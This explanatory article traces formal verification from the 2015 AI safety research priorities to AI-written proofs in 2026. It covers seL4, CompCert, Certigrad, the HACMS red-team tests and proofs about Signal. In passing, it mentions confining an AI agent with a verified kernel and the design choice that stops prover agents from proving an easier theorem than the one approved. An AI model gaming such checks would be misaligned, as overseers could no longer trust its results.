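# Formal verification of learning and self-modifying agents as a 2015 AI safety priority

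## What formal verification is and what the 2015 priorities asked of it

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a precisely stated property in every case the property covers. The system can be a computer program, a chip or a mathematical model of a moving machine such as a car. Computer scientists developed the method for conventional software and hardware, where it supplements testing. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark proposed it as a route to safe AI and put it first among four areas of computer science research on robust AI. Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, Dewey then worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Tegmark is an MIT physicist who was president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned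 with large-scale risks from technology. They wanted proofs about machines that act in a world their designers only partly know, about systems that learn their behavior, and eventually about systems that rewrite themselves.

### A test and a proof

*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) introduces its method with a programming mistake involving softplus, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth function often used in machine learning. A program that trains a network containing softplus needs the function's derivative, eˣ/(1 + eˣ), to work out how to adjust the network, but the programmer writes 1/(1 + eˣ) instead. A test runs the program on some inputs and compares the outputs with known answers. At x = 0 the wrong program returns one half, which is correct, so a programmer who tested only that input would miss the mistake. A test at x = 1 would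 reveal it, because the program returns about 0.27 instead of about 0.73, but no number of tests can cover every input.

In a real machine learning system, the correct answers are often unknown too. A wrong derivative may stall training, but so may noisy data, a badly chosen model or numerical instability, and developers tend to blame one of those. Selsam and colleagues mention a bug report for Theano, a machine learning library then almost ten years old, about a model whose error kept growing in the middle of training. The developers ran experiments and compared Theano with other systems before they agreed that a bug was the most likely cause, and they still had not found it when the paper appeared.

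To prove the program correct, the programmer first states that for every real number x, the output should equal the derivative of softplus at x. Selsam and colleagues do this in Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The proof starts by letting x stand for an arbitrary real number, so that whatever follows holds for all real numbers. The programmer then replaces both functions by their formulas and applies the usual rules for derivatives. This leaves one equation to prove, 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ). It holds only at x = 0, so the proof fails, and the right-hand side is what the program should have returned. Once the programmer corrects the formula, the same steps produce a complete proof. A small separate program can check that proof, so nobody has to understand it to rely on it.

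The method also worked on a larger program. Certigrad, which Selsam and colleagues built in Lean, trains models that make random choices as they compute. It estimates the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters θ, from random samples, and any single estimate will be somewhat off. Their main theorem establishes that the errors average out:

E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇θ E[cost(g, X)]

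Here g is the model, X the values that its random choices produce, bprop the program's estimate of the gradient, cost the quantity that training tries to reduce, and E the average over the random choices. While proving the theorem, they found two errors in a short piece of code that stores results for reuse, and gaps in their first version of the theorem, such as the missing condition that every node in the model has a unique identifier. On a small image model, the finished system learned as well as the widely used library TensorFlow and took 7 percent longer for each pass through the data. The theorem covers only the gradients, so it does not show that the trained model is accurate or safe.

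### The form of a verification theorem

Russell and colleagues give the general form of such a result for an agent, a system that perceives and acts in an environment: "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." The requirements ψ are the specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The assumptions φ cover whatever the proof takes for granted about the world or the machine the system runs on.

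In the softplus example, ψ is the condition that the program's output equals the derivative. φ includes the easily overlooked assumption that numbers are exact, whereas a computer rounds them to a limited number of digits. Selsam and colleagues acknowledge that running Certigrad on rounded numbers technically invalidates its specification. They also used Eigen, a fast library they had not verified, for the matrix arithmetic, so the theorem applies to the running program only if Eigen computes what their formal definitions prescribe.

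The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be correct for the proof to establish what it is meant to. It includes the specification, the model of the machine, the proof checker and any axioms used. A single careless axiom can make a proof worthless. Selsam and colleagues give the example of assuming that x/x = 1 without excluding x = 0. It follows that 0 = 0 · 1 = 0 · (0/0) = (0 · 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1, and from 0 = 1 one can prove anything, including that a faulty program is correct. Their own first draft used axioms with missing conditions. When they fixed these axioms, they had to add two conditions to the main theorem, but the code did not change.

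Russell and colleagues name two ways an agent with a valid proof can still turn out badly. The real world may violate the assumptions φ, in which case the theorem implies nothing about the agent's behavior. Or the agent may satisfy ψ but behave in ways nobody wants, because ψ was the wrong requirement. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible can empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again. The two failures can also combine, when a requirement that is harmless while φ holds does damage once φ fails. Proof offers no straightforward protection against a wrong ψ, because "beneficial" has no formal definition to check ψ against. Russell and colleagues therefore treat the choice of requirements as a separate research area, which they call validity.

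People found the main Certigrad proof, with some automated help, and Lean checked it. Other tools search for proofs unaided. Such a verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question put to it. Take a claim of the form "if φ then ψ", such as "if x is between 0 and 1, then eˣ/(1 + eˣ) is below 1". A simple verifier might bound the top and bottom of the fraction separately. The top is at most e, about 2.72, and the bottom is at least 2, so the fraction is at most 1.36. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, so a tool that stopped there would have to answer "unknown", making it sound but incomplete. If the verifier cuts the range into three equal parts and repeats the calculation on each, the bounds fall to about 0.70, 0.81 and 0.92. That proves the claim but takes three times as much calculation.

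### The conference and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in 2015, according to Open Philanthropy, which later funded part of the institute's research program. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted their priorities with input from attendees. Their text became the basis of the institute's open letter of January 2015, which has the same title. More than 8,000 people signed the letter, including Demis Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The signatures are evidence of support for research on robust AI in general. The letter mentions formal methods once, in a list of relevant disciplines, and the attached document covers verification. The verification passages in the draft of 23 January 2015 are nearly the same as those in the version that *AI Magazine* printed that December.

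The four areas in the article cover different questions. For verification the question is "Did I build the system right?" and for validity it is "Did I build the right system?" Security is about preventing deliberate manipulation, and control is about whether people can still correct a system after it starts running. Russell and colleagues define verification as any method that gives high confidence that a system will satisfy a set of formal constraints, so it can include statistical guarantees as well as proofs.

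### Hopes for the short term

Russell and colleagues cite two precedents from conventional software: seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, and HACMS, a program at the US defense research agency DARPA to develop high-assurance software. At a minimum, they hope AI systems will run on similarly verified foundations. Such proofs can rule out many crashes and unsafe operations, but they don't show what the AI system running on top will decide to do.

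Russell and colleagues also hope to verify the design of the AI system itself, particularly if it has a "componentized architecture", in which separate modules predict, estimate the current state of the world, rank outcomes, choose actions and learn. Engineers would prove something about each module and derive a property of the whole from the way the modules connect. In the notation above, one module's ψ has to supply part of another module's φ. For example, a planner might be proven to avoid every obstacle whose position it knows to within ten centimeters, but that proof is useful only if the module that estimates positions is guaranteed to be that accurate. Some results on control systems already took this form. For richer agents, such as those that mix deliberation with fast reactions, they admit that researchers lack the formal "algebra" to define, explore and rank the possible designs.

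φ poses a harder problem. Conventional software runs on a fixed, known machine that an engineer can describe in full, but a robot operates in an environment that its designer knows only partly at best. Russell and colleagues suggest proving that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, so that the theorem does not depend on the real environment. This is a weaker result. For example, one might prove that a car brakes whenever its software detects a pedestrian without knowing how often the software misses one.

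Designers who cannot describe the environment in advance often let the system learn, which makes verification harder still. In 2015, statistical learning theory could guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learned rule would err on at most a fraction ε of new cases. This is weaker than a verification theorem, which allows no errors. The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions φ about the environment. Most such results assume that all cases come independently from one unchanging source, or that a single agent of simple design can observe the full state of its world. Russell and colleagues call these settings somewhat unrealistic and add that even there a meaningful guarantee requires prohibitively large samples.

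A more basic question is whether the code correctly implements its learning algorithm, which Selsam and colleagues later answered for Certigrad's gradients. Russell and colleagues cite some early work on verifying neural networks, and also "partial programs", in which the designer fixes the structure of an agent's behavior and learning fills in the rest. They conclude that much remains to be done before anyone can be confident that a learning agent will learn to meet its design criteria in realistic contexts.

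### Hopes for the long term

The second half of the article deals with systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues argue that a non-negligible chance of such systems justifies a modest investment in research, as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. Verified software and hardware would become more valuable as the systems built on them grew more powerful. If researchers understood well how properties extend from components to entire systems, even very large systems could have certain kinds of safety guarantee. That understanding would require a theory much like the one Russell and colleagues had just admitted was missing.

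Only the long-term priorities include the hope of verifying systems that modify, extend or improve themselves, possibly many times in succession. A proof about a program is of little use if the program later replaces itself, unless some argument extends the guarantee to the new version. Russell and colleagues report that Gödel's incompleteness theorem blocks the obvious argument, and that it is not yet clear whether or how anyone can overcome the problem.

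Russell and colleagues also want a general theory that links specifications to physical states of affairs. They note that formal verification is often hard to apply to physical systems, especially those not designed with verification in mind. With such a theory, engineers might use formal tools to anticipate and control systems that approximate rational agents, as well as systems that do not fit the usual model of an agent well, such as powerful prediction systems and theorem provers. They might even be able to demonstrate rigorously that a system cannot take certain kinds of action or carry out certain kinds of reasoning. This is probably the most ambitious hope in the article. It is also among the vaguest, since the article proposes no method for building the theory.

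### The doubt in the companion survey

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion document from the Future of Life Institute, repeats most of these passages and adds a doubt that the article does not contain. It suggests that good software engineering methods and standards might be a better source of confidence in large AI systems than formal verification. Even if the proofs are possible and verification is best in the long run, it could still be "prohibitively expensive to the teams that are closest to building" superintelligence when superintelligence becomes feasible.

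For that case the institute asked which bugs would be most hazardous, and it listed four kinds:

- bugs that lie dormant in ordinary testing and appear in larger settings given enough time, for example integer overflows or accumulated numerical error;
- bugs that come from differences in libraries, environment or hardware;
- "Heisenbugs", which occur in practice but not in a debugging environment;
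- bugs that are hard to reproduce, for instance because they depend on the timing of parallel processes or on a random number generator.

Testing can miss all of these problems, and a proof can miss some of them too, because its assumptions may not hold on the machine that runs the program. Certigrad's theorem rules out accumulated numerical error only by treating numbers as exact, and it rules out a faulty matrix library only by assuming that Eigen is correct. The institute had practical remedies in mind: programming languages that raise an error when a number overflows, better quality control for popular machine learning libraries, and standards for portability.

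### What the 2015 grants paid for

Musk gave $10 million for research after the open letter. The institute listed verification first among the example topics in its call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), and expected about half of the money to go to computer science. Nearly 300 applicants responded. In *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the institute announced that 37 teams would receive about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy. Three of the projects had formal verification as their stated subject, and they received $337,563 between them, roughly 5 percent of the total.

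The largest of the three grants, $200,000, went to André Platzer at Carnegie Mellon. According to the institute's profile *AI Researcher Andre Platzer*, Platzer's group already had a tool, KeYmaera, for proofs about machines that combine computer decisions with physical motion. Using it on an aircraft collision avoidance system had taken considerable effort, and the grant was meant to reduce that effort for systems containing AI. In the first year the group released the source code of a new version and developed explicit proof certificates, which a simple program can check without relying on whoever produced them. They left modeling AI-based systems to the second year.

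Alex Aiken at Stanford received $100,813 for *Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems*. Aiken argued that AI software seems to degrade gracefully when it contains errors, which makes it nearly impossible to verify by experiment. Aiken planned to write several standard algorithms for probabilistic reasoning and prove each one correct. Certigrad closely resembles this plan, and Selsam and colleagues thank the institute for a grant, so a connection with Aiken's project is likely. It is not certain, because they give only the grant's number, and Percy Liang, one of the three, held a grant from the same competition.

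Ramana Kumar, a doctoral student at Cambridge, received $36,750 to develop a toy model of agents that reason about their own modifications (Revathi Kumar, *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar*, 2016). About a year and a half after the institute announced the grants, Kumar and Fallenstein reported a partial proof and more difficulty than they had expected in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (2017). Kumar estimated that a self-improving agent in a simple simulated world would take four person-years, on top of more than 25 already spent on the underlying tools. Their slides said of formal methods for AI in general: "Proofs are premature: specifications for AI still unclear."

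Two other grants touched on the subject. Stefano Ermon proposed "certificates" of accuracy for probabilistic reasoning, modeled on formal verification. Bas Steunebrink, at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, argued against proofs, objecting that they rest on idealized assumptions about the world, that self-modifying systems which depend on them run into logical obstacles, and that finding useful changes that can be proved beneficial takes either great foresight or an intractable search. Steunebrink proposed instead letting a system make small, reversible changes and keep those that experience supported.

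The small share for verification may not reflect how the institute valued it, because the call was meant for work that conventional funders would not support, and DARPA was already paying for verified software. But the sums limited what the projects could be expected to achieve. Open Philanthropy reviewed the program after a year and a half and noted that many of the three-year projects had budgets averaging about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost.

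### The separate hopes

1. Verified foundations: AI systems run on software and hardware with proofs against large classes of bugs.
2. Verified designs: engineers prove properties of an agent from guarantees about its modules and the connections between them.
3. Correctness relative to knowledge: a proof establishes that an autonomous system acts correctly given what it knows, without a model of the real environment.
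4. Learning agents: the code correctly implements its learning algorithm, and there is high confidence that the agent will learn to satisfy its design criteria in realistic contexts.
5. Whole systems: a theory of composition extends safety properties from components to very large and very capable systems.
6. Self-modification: guarantees survive when a system modifies, extends or improves itself many times in succession.
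7. The physical world: a general theory links specifications to physical states, so that formal tools can constrain what a real system does.

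## Verified software, from seL4 to proofs written by AI

Verified foundations had the strongest record of the seven hopes in 2015. Researchers had already proved an operating-system kernel and a C compiler correct, though each proof took years of expert work. In 2026, AI systems wrote proofs about widely used programs within weeks. The new proofs depend on the same kinds of assumption as the old ones, and most of the bugs found in verified software come from those assumptions.

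### The proof of seL4

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and the processor for all other programs, so a bug in it can compromise them all. seL4 is a small kernel from the Australian research institute NICTA, with about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the C code does only what its specification allows (*seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, 2009).

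The seL4 team worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification, about 4,900 lines long, defines what each operation does but not how. For example, its scheduler may pick any thread (a running strand of a program) that is ready. The executable specification, which they generated from a prototype written in Haskell, defines how each operation works. Its scheduler searches lists of threads in order of priority. The C code adds the data structures that make this search fast.

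Refinement connects the three. A concrete description refines an abstract one if everything the concrete one can do is something the abstract one permits. To prove it, the team defined a relation R, which holds between an abstract state a and a concrete state c when c represents a. They then showed, for every step the concrete kernel can take:

if R(a, c) and c → c′, then there is a state a′ with a → a′ and R(a′, c′)

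The arrow stands for one step, such as a call from an application. If the two descriptions start in matching states, they still match after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. The team proved one such result for the C code against the executable specification and another for the executable specification against the abstract one. Together, the two results show that the C code refines the abstract specification. The abstract kernel never crashes, so the C code never crashes as long as the assumptions hold.

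Most kernel operations are safe only if memory is already in a consistent state. Deleting an object, for instance, could destroy part of another object if the two overlapped. The team therefore had to prove invariants, which are facts that hold in every state the kernel can reach, such as that objects do not overlap and that each reference points to an object of the right type. Much of the work went into showing that every operation preserves every invariant.

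The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. It took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse and 11 into seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues estimated that proving another similar kernel would take 6. The work also uncovered 144 defects in the code, after earlier use of the kernel had revealed 16.

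The 2009 theorem depended on the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware being correct. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) removed the need to trust the compiler. They used a formal model of the ARM processor to translate the compiled binary into a mathematical description of what it computes. For each function, automatic provers then showed that this description matched the meaning of the C source. A compiler error in any of those functions would have made the match fail.

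Refinement preserves most properties of the specification in the code, but it does not preserve secrecy. If the specification lets the scheduler pick any ready thread, code that picks one according to the digits of a secret key is a valid refinement, and another application could work out the key by watching the schedule. The seL4 researchers had to eliminate such free choices before they could prove confidentiality, which means that an application cannot learn information without authorization. The proof did not cover leaks through timing.

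The proofs need continual work as the kernel changes. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends them, finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit ARM processors in August 2026. In June it had proved the C code correct for a version of seL4 that supports mixed-criticality systems, such as cars, in which vital and less vital software share a computer. This had been a priority for years, but the proof so far covers only RISC-V, an open processor design. Until June 2026, the confidentiality proof applied only to systems with a single fixed schedule built into the kernel. Proofcraft has since verified a version that can switch between schedules.

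### CompCert and semantic preservation

Sewell and colleagues' check applies to one binary and has to run again whenever the compiler produces a new one. Xavier Leroy, at the French institute Inria, instead proved a theorem about a compiler, CompCert, which translates C into machine-level code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. The 2015 priorities do not mention CompCert.

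The theorem, which Leroy describes in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009), establishes semantic preservation. Let S be any C program and T the program that CompCert produces from it:

if S has no undefined behavior, then beh(T) ⊆ beh(S)

Here beh(P) is the set of observable behaviors of a program P. An observable behavior is a sequence of inputs and outputs, together with whether the program stops or runs forever. The two sets need not be equal, because C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which a program evaluates parts of an expression. The theorem implies nothing about T if S has undefined behavior, which means that S performs an operation for which the C standard fixes no result, such as reading past the end of an array. The theorem also does not cover running time, and it assumes that memory never runs out.

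CompCert compiles a program in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages. Leroy and colleagues proved preservation for each pass, and the inclusions chain together. For the pass that assigns variables to the processor's registers, they left the search for a good assignment unverified and proved that a checker correctly rejects bad ones. This was easier than proving the search correct.

CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in Rocq, the proof assistant then called Coq. About 14 percent of those lines were the compiler and 76 percent the proof, or more than five lines of proof per line of compiler. Programs compiled with CompCert ran about 12 percent slower than those compiled with GCC, a standard compiler, at its second optimization level. The theorem would also hold for a compiler that rejected every program, so Leroy had to show CompCert's speed and range by experiment.

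### The HACMS aircraft

The best-known practical test of seL4 came from HACMS, a program DARPA began in 2012. A red team of professional hackers attacked the program's vehicles before and after engineers rebuilt their software. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the red team took control of a small quadcopter at the start. Engineers then rewrote its software, partly in programming languages that rule out common errors such as writing past the end of a buffer, and the red team could no longer break in, even with the source code.

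The second aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry a pilot. Engineers put seL4 on its mission computer and confined Linux, which ran the camera, to a virtual machine. They gave the red team access to the virtual machine from the outset, as if an attack on it had already succeeded. According to Kevin Hartnett's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016), the red team had six weeks but could not get out of the virtual machine or disrupt the helicopter's operation.

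Nobody had verified Linux or most of the other software on board. The kernel protected the helicopter because its proof covers isolation, which holds however badly the isolated program behaves. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to run an unverified AI system on verified foundations, but this was a test of intruders by one team with limited time. The kernel would not have stopped a flight controller from carrying out its own poor decisions.

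### Bugs in verified systems

Verified software can still fail, and two studies looked for such failures. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen, Eide and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a program that generates random C programs without undefined behavior. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. Any disagreement meant at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes crashed or silently produced wrong code.

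CompCert did far better, though its early versions produced some wrong code because of bugs in a front end that Leroy's team had not verified. Csmith found many errors in the middle stages of the other compilers, which optimize code, but none in those stages of CompCert. By early 2011 CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, even after about six years of processor time.

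Another CompCert bug came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. A PowerPC instruction that reserves memory has only 16 bits for the amount, but the model set no such limit. The compiler's proof was valid for the model, yet the compiler could emit a number too large for the real instruction. The assembler, which runs next, rejected the number, so no faulty program resulted.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and colleagues report 16 bugs they found by examining IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified distributed systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in specifications and two in verification tools. Chapar's proof, for example, relied on the network never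 delivering a message twice, but the network Chapar used could do so. One of the tools could treat a crash of its underlying prover as a successful proof.

They searched specifically for bugs in the verified protocols and found none. Most of the faults were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, and a testing tool they built for that boundary automatically detected 13 of the 16 faults. Both studies suggest that proofs remove the errors they cover and that testing should concentrate on the proofs' assumptions.

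### How AI cut the cost

At the end of 2025, seL4 was still the standard illustration of why few projects could afford verification. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), for example, contrasts seL4's 20 person-years and 23 lines of proof per line of code with the growing ability of language models to write proofs. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) similarly argued in *Prediction* that proofs suit language models unusually well, because it does no harm if a model makes something up, since the proof checker rejects the invalid proof and the model tries again.

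The prediction came true within a year. In October 2026 Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, which describes how they used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing, in which a program feeds a library vast numbers of odd inputs and checks for crashes. Each fuzz test calls the library through a small program called an entry point.

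Anthropic and Theorem turned these fuzz tests, which check a program only on the inputs they try, into theorems. To prove one, Claude had to show that for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put in the code). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude did this for 239 entry points in a few weeks, and Rocq's small proof-checking kernel verified the proofs.

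The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a binary of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

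The theorem assumes a single-threaded program that contains all its libraries and runs under Linux on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. OpenNET notes that problems with multiple threads, dynamic linking (loading libraries while a program runs) and faulty hardware remain possible. The theorem also doesn't cover most servers and desktop computers, which have x86 processors and run different binaries of the same libraries. Others have started to verify x86 binaries. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about an entire x86 program running under Linux. The security firms Zellic and V12 produced the proof by combining AI models with expert guidance.

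The absence of crashes is also a weak property, because a library that ignored its input and stopped immediately would have it. Anthropic and Theorem tried stronger specifications in two further cases. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python. Such a proof can't show that the description matches the Python people use, so the interpreter still had to be compared with CPython, the standard one. The two agreed on 99.95 percent of more than 1.7 million random programs, and OpenNET describes the remaining differences as known edge cases.

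### The proofs about Signal

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs about a much richer property of the code behind Signal, a messaging service whose encryption is meant to keep messages private even from the company that carries them. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol, directly from its machine code. They call these the first proofs to connect a protocol's guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic implementation.

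In their system, also called AlphaProof Code, one agent writes specifications in Lean under human guidance. A formal model of 64-bit ARM code defines what each machine instruction does. A team of prover agents searches for proofs without human help. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the specification that people approved, so an agent cannot succeed by proving an easier theorem.

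Two of the properties concern stolen keys. Forward secrecy means an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. Post-compromise security means a conversation becomes private again once the two sides have exchanged new keys after a theft. Other theorems cover authentication and the secrecy of the handshake that opens a conversation.

Chaudhuri and colleagues gave two kinds of proof. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption cannot be broken without the key, and covers everything an attacker could do by combining messages and known keys. A computational proof is more realistic. It lets the attacker run any efficient algorithm and bounds the chance of success, provided the underlying ciphers are as strong as cryptographers believe. The computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers, and only the symbolic proof of handshake secrecy covers a future attacker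 with a quantum computer.

The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor semantics. The company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a lower figure of over three million lines. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the work took four weeks and that the agents flagged about 1 percent of the codebase for closer human review.

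The team verified a small command-line program, linked with libsignal, that sets up a conversation between two people and exchanges messages. The proofs don't cover key generation, so if a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could read the messages even though all the theorems held.

The team also tested the specifications, which matters because a specification can be so loose that faulty code satisfies it. They put two historical bugs back into copies of the program, and the agents proved that each bug violated a symbolic security theorem. This shows that the specifications exclude two known errors, but not that they exclude every error a user would care about.

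### A comparison with seL4

| Project | What the proof establishes | Size of the proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | The C code does only what the specification allows | 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C | 20 person-years |
| CompCert (2009) | Compiled programs behave as their source code allows | 42,000 lines, including the compiler | 3 person-years |
| Anthropic and Theorem (2026) | Programs with 239 entry points do not crash on inputs under 64 MB | 180 million lines | A few weeks |
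| AlphaProof Code (2026) | One-to-one messaging through libsignal is secure in several defined senses | 6.5 million lines, on 26,000 trusted lines | Four weeks |

The AI-written proofs are much longer than seL4's relative to the code they cover. Claude's 600,000 lines for 18,000 instructions come to about 33 lines per instruction. One line of C usually becomes several instructions, so the ratio for each line of source code is probably several times seL4's 23. Length matters less than it used to, because one machine writes the proof and another checks it, so people only have to read the specification and the model of the computer.

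The last column overstates the difference because it compares calendar weeks with person-years. But even if all 15 people who signed Anthropic's report had worked on it full time for a month, the total would be 15 person-months, compared with 132 for the part of the proof specific to seL4. The Signal paper has nine authors, whose full-time work over four weeks would come to about eight person-months. These estimates leave out the cost of computing and the decades of work behind Rocq and Lean. The theorems also differ in scope, since seL4's covers the full behavior of a kernel, while Claude's rule out only crashes. Even allowing generously for all this, the labor needed for a proof has fallen steeply.

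Theorem reports that its *lf-lean* project made verified translation from Rocq to Lean 350 times faster than manual work. Verified Garbage (2026), a cryptography library that language models wrote entirely in assembly code, has proofs for six processor families. The proofs show that each algorithm is correct and that its running time does not depend on secret data. The theorems about seL4 and CompCert do not cover such timing leaks.

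In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate CPython functions into Lean line by line and prove theorems about the translations. The agents have finished 4,071 functions, about 16 percent of the program. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for errors that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. The theorems apply to the Lean translations, and only tests on tens of thousands of inputs link a translation to the original C. By contrast, Claude's proofs about the OSS-Fuzz libraries apply to the compiled code itself.

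People still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and choosing the right model and assumptions. The Signal project, for example, has 26,000 trusted lines, three times as many as the C code of seL4, and an error in them could make a valid proof misleading. The software engineer Alperen Keles is optimistic about the technology but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified". Hearing that someone has verified a system does not make Keles very confident in it (*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, 2026).

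### Verified code beneath an AI system

AI systems run on kernels, compilers, file readers and encryption like any other software, so they benefit directly from these proofs. A flaw in one file-reading library could let an attacker take over a server and copy a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarizes, in one sentence, a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the research organization RAND, proposes data centers with strictly separated zones, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and formally verified protocols for communication between the zones. The aim is to protect trained models from the most capable foreign governments.

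A verified kernel could also confine an AI agent, as seL4 confined Linux on the helicopter. The agent could not read or change another program's memory without permission. But a useful agent needs permissions, such as to send messages, edit files or run code. The kernel can control whether the agent may send messages, but its proof does not cover whether those messages are helpful or fraudulent.

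Selsam, Liang and Dill proved that Certigrad computes its gradients correctly, which takes verification one step closer to the AI system, into the code that trains it. Their theorem implies nothing about what the trained model will do, because it covers any data and any cost that meet its conditions. If a developer used Certigrad to train one model on correctly labeled pictures of cats and dogs, and a second on the same pictures with the labels swapped, the theorem would hold for both runs, even though the second model would learn to call cats dogs and dogs cats.

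Even with correct gradients, training can take steps that are too large or stop at a poor result. A model that reaches a low loss on the training data may still behave differently on new inputs, and the loss may be a bad measure of what the developers wanted. A proof that covered rounded numbers and the matrix library would strengthen Certigrad's theorem, and the machine-code methods of 2026 might make such a proof practical, but it would solve none of these problems. Even a fully verified computer would faithfully run a harmful model, so a guarantee about behavior has to come from analyzing the trained model itself or from limiting the actions it can take.

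## Proving that an autonomous system acts correctly on what it knows

Many autonomous machines leave high-level decisions to a conventional program, even when a neural network interprets the camera images or steers. Engineers can try to prove that such a program acts correctly given the information it has, as researchers hoped to do in 2015. Russell and colleagues cited *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013), which describes attempts to do this for a rescue robot, a group of satellites and a car.

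### Checking beliefs instead of the world

Dennis and colleagues divide a machine into a control system, which handles continuous quantities such as fuel pressure, and a rational agent. The agent is a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and it makes the decisions a pilot or operator would otherwise make. A layer between the two turns measurements into beliefs, for example a drop in fuel pressure into "this thruster is broken".

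The usual safety property in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, is □¬bad, which means that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes that". Proving this requires no model of the real world, but the agent's belief may be false.

To prove such properties, they used model checking, in which a tool explores every possible execution of a system. Their tool ran the agent's actual code. Each time the agent acted, the tool tried every combination of beliefs that the sensors might supply next, including contradictory ones. In the car study, it tested the case of a driver braking and accelerating at once.

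The rescue robot searches a grid of nine squares for a buried person. Model checking showed that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. That does not yet mean it will find anyone, so Dennis and colleagues added three assumptions:

- the robot believes it sees a person exactly when the two are in the same square;
- the robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there;
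- the person stays in one square.

Suppose the robot never believes it sees the person. Then it eventually believes it has visited every square, and by the second assumption it really has. So at some point it was in the person's square, and by the first assumption it then believed it saw the person. This contradicts the supposition, so the robot does find the person. Without the third assumption the proof fails, because the person could always be somewhere else. The theorem states all three assumptions explicitly, whereas in a simulation they might be hidden in the code.

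The satellite software had to move satellites into formation and cope with a broken fuel line. The team had already tested it in simulation and on a physical test rig, but model checking still exposed missing plans, such as one for a thruster that failed again after a successful repair. The number of states the tool explored rose from 33 with no thruster failures to 16,609 when any of three thrusters could fail, and the time it took rose from 10 seconds to 79 minutes. Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove that a satellite reaches its position despite repairable failures, but they could check this for only one of the three thrusters.

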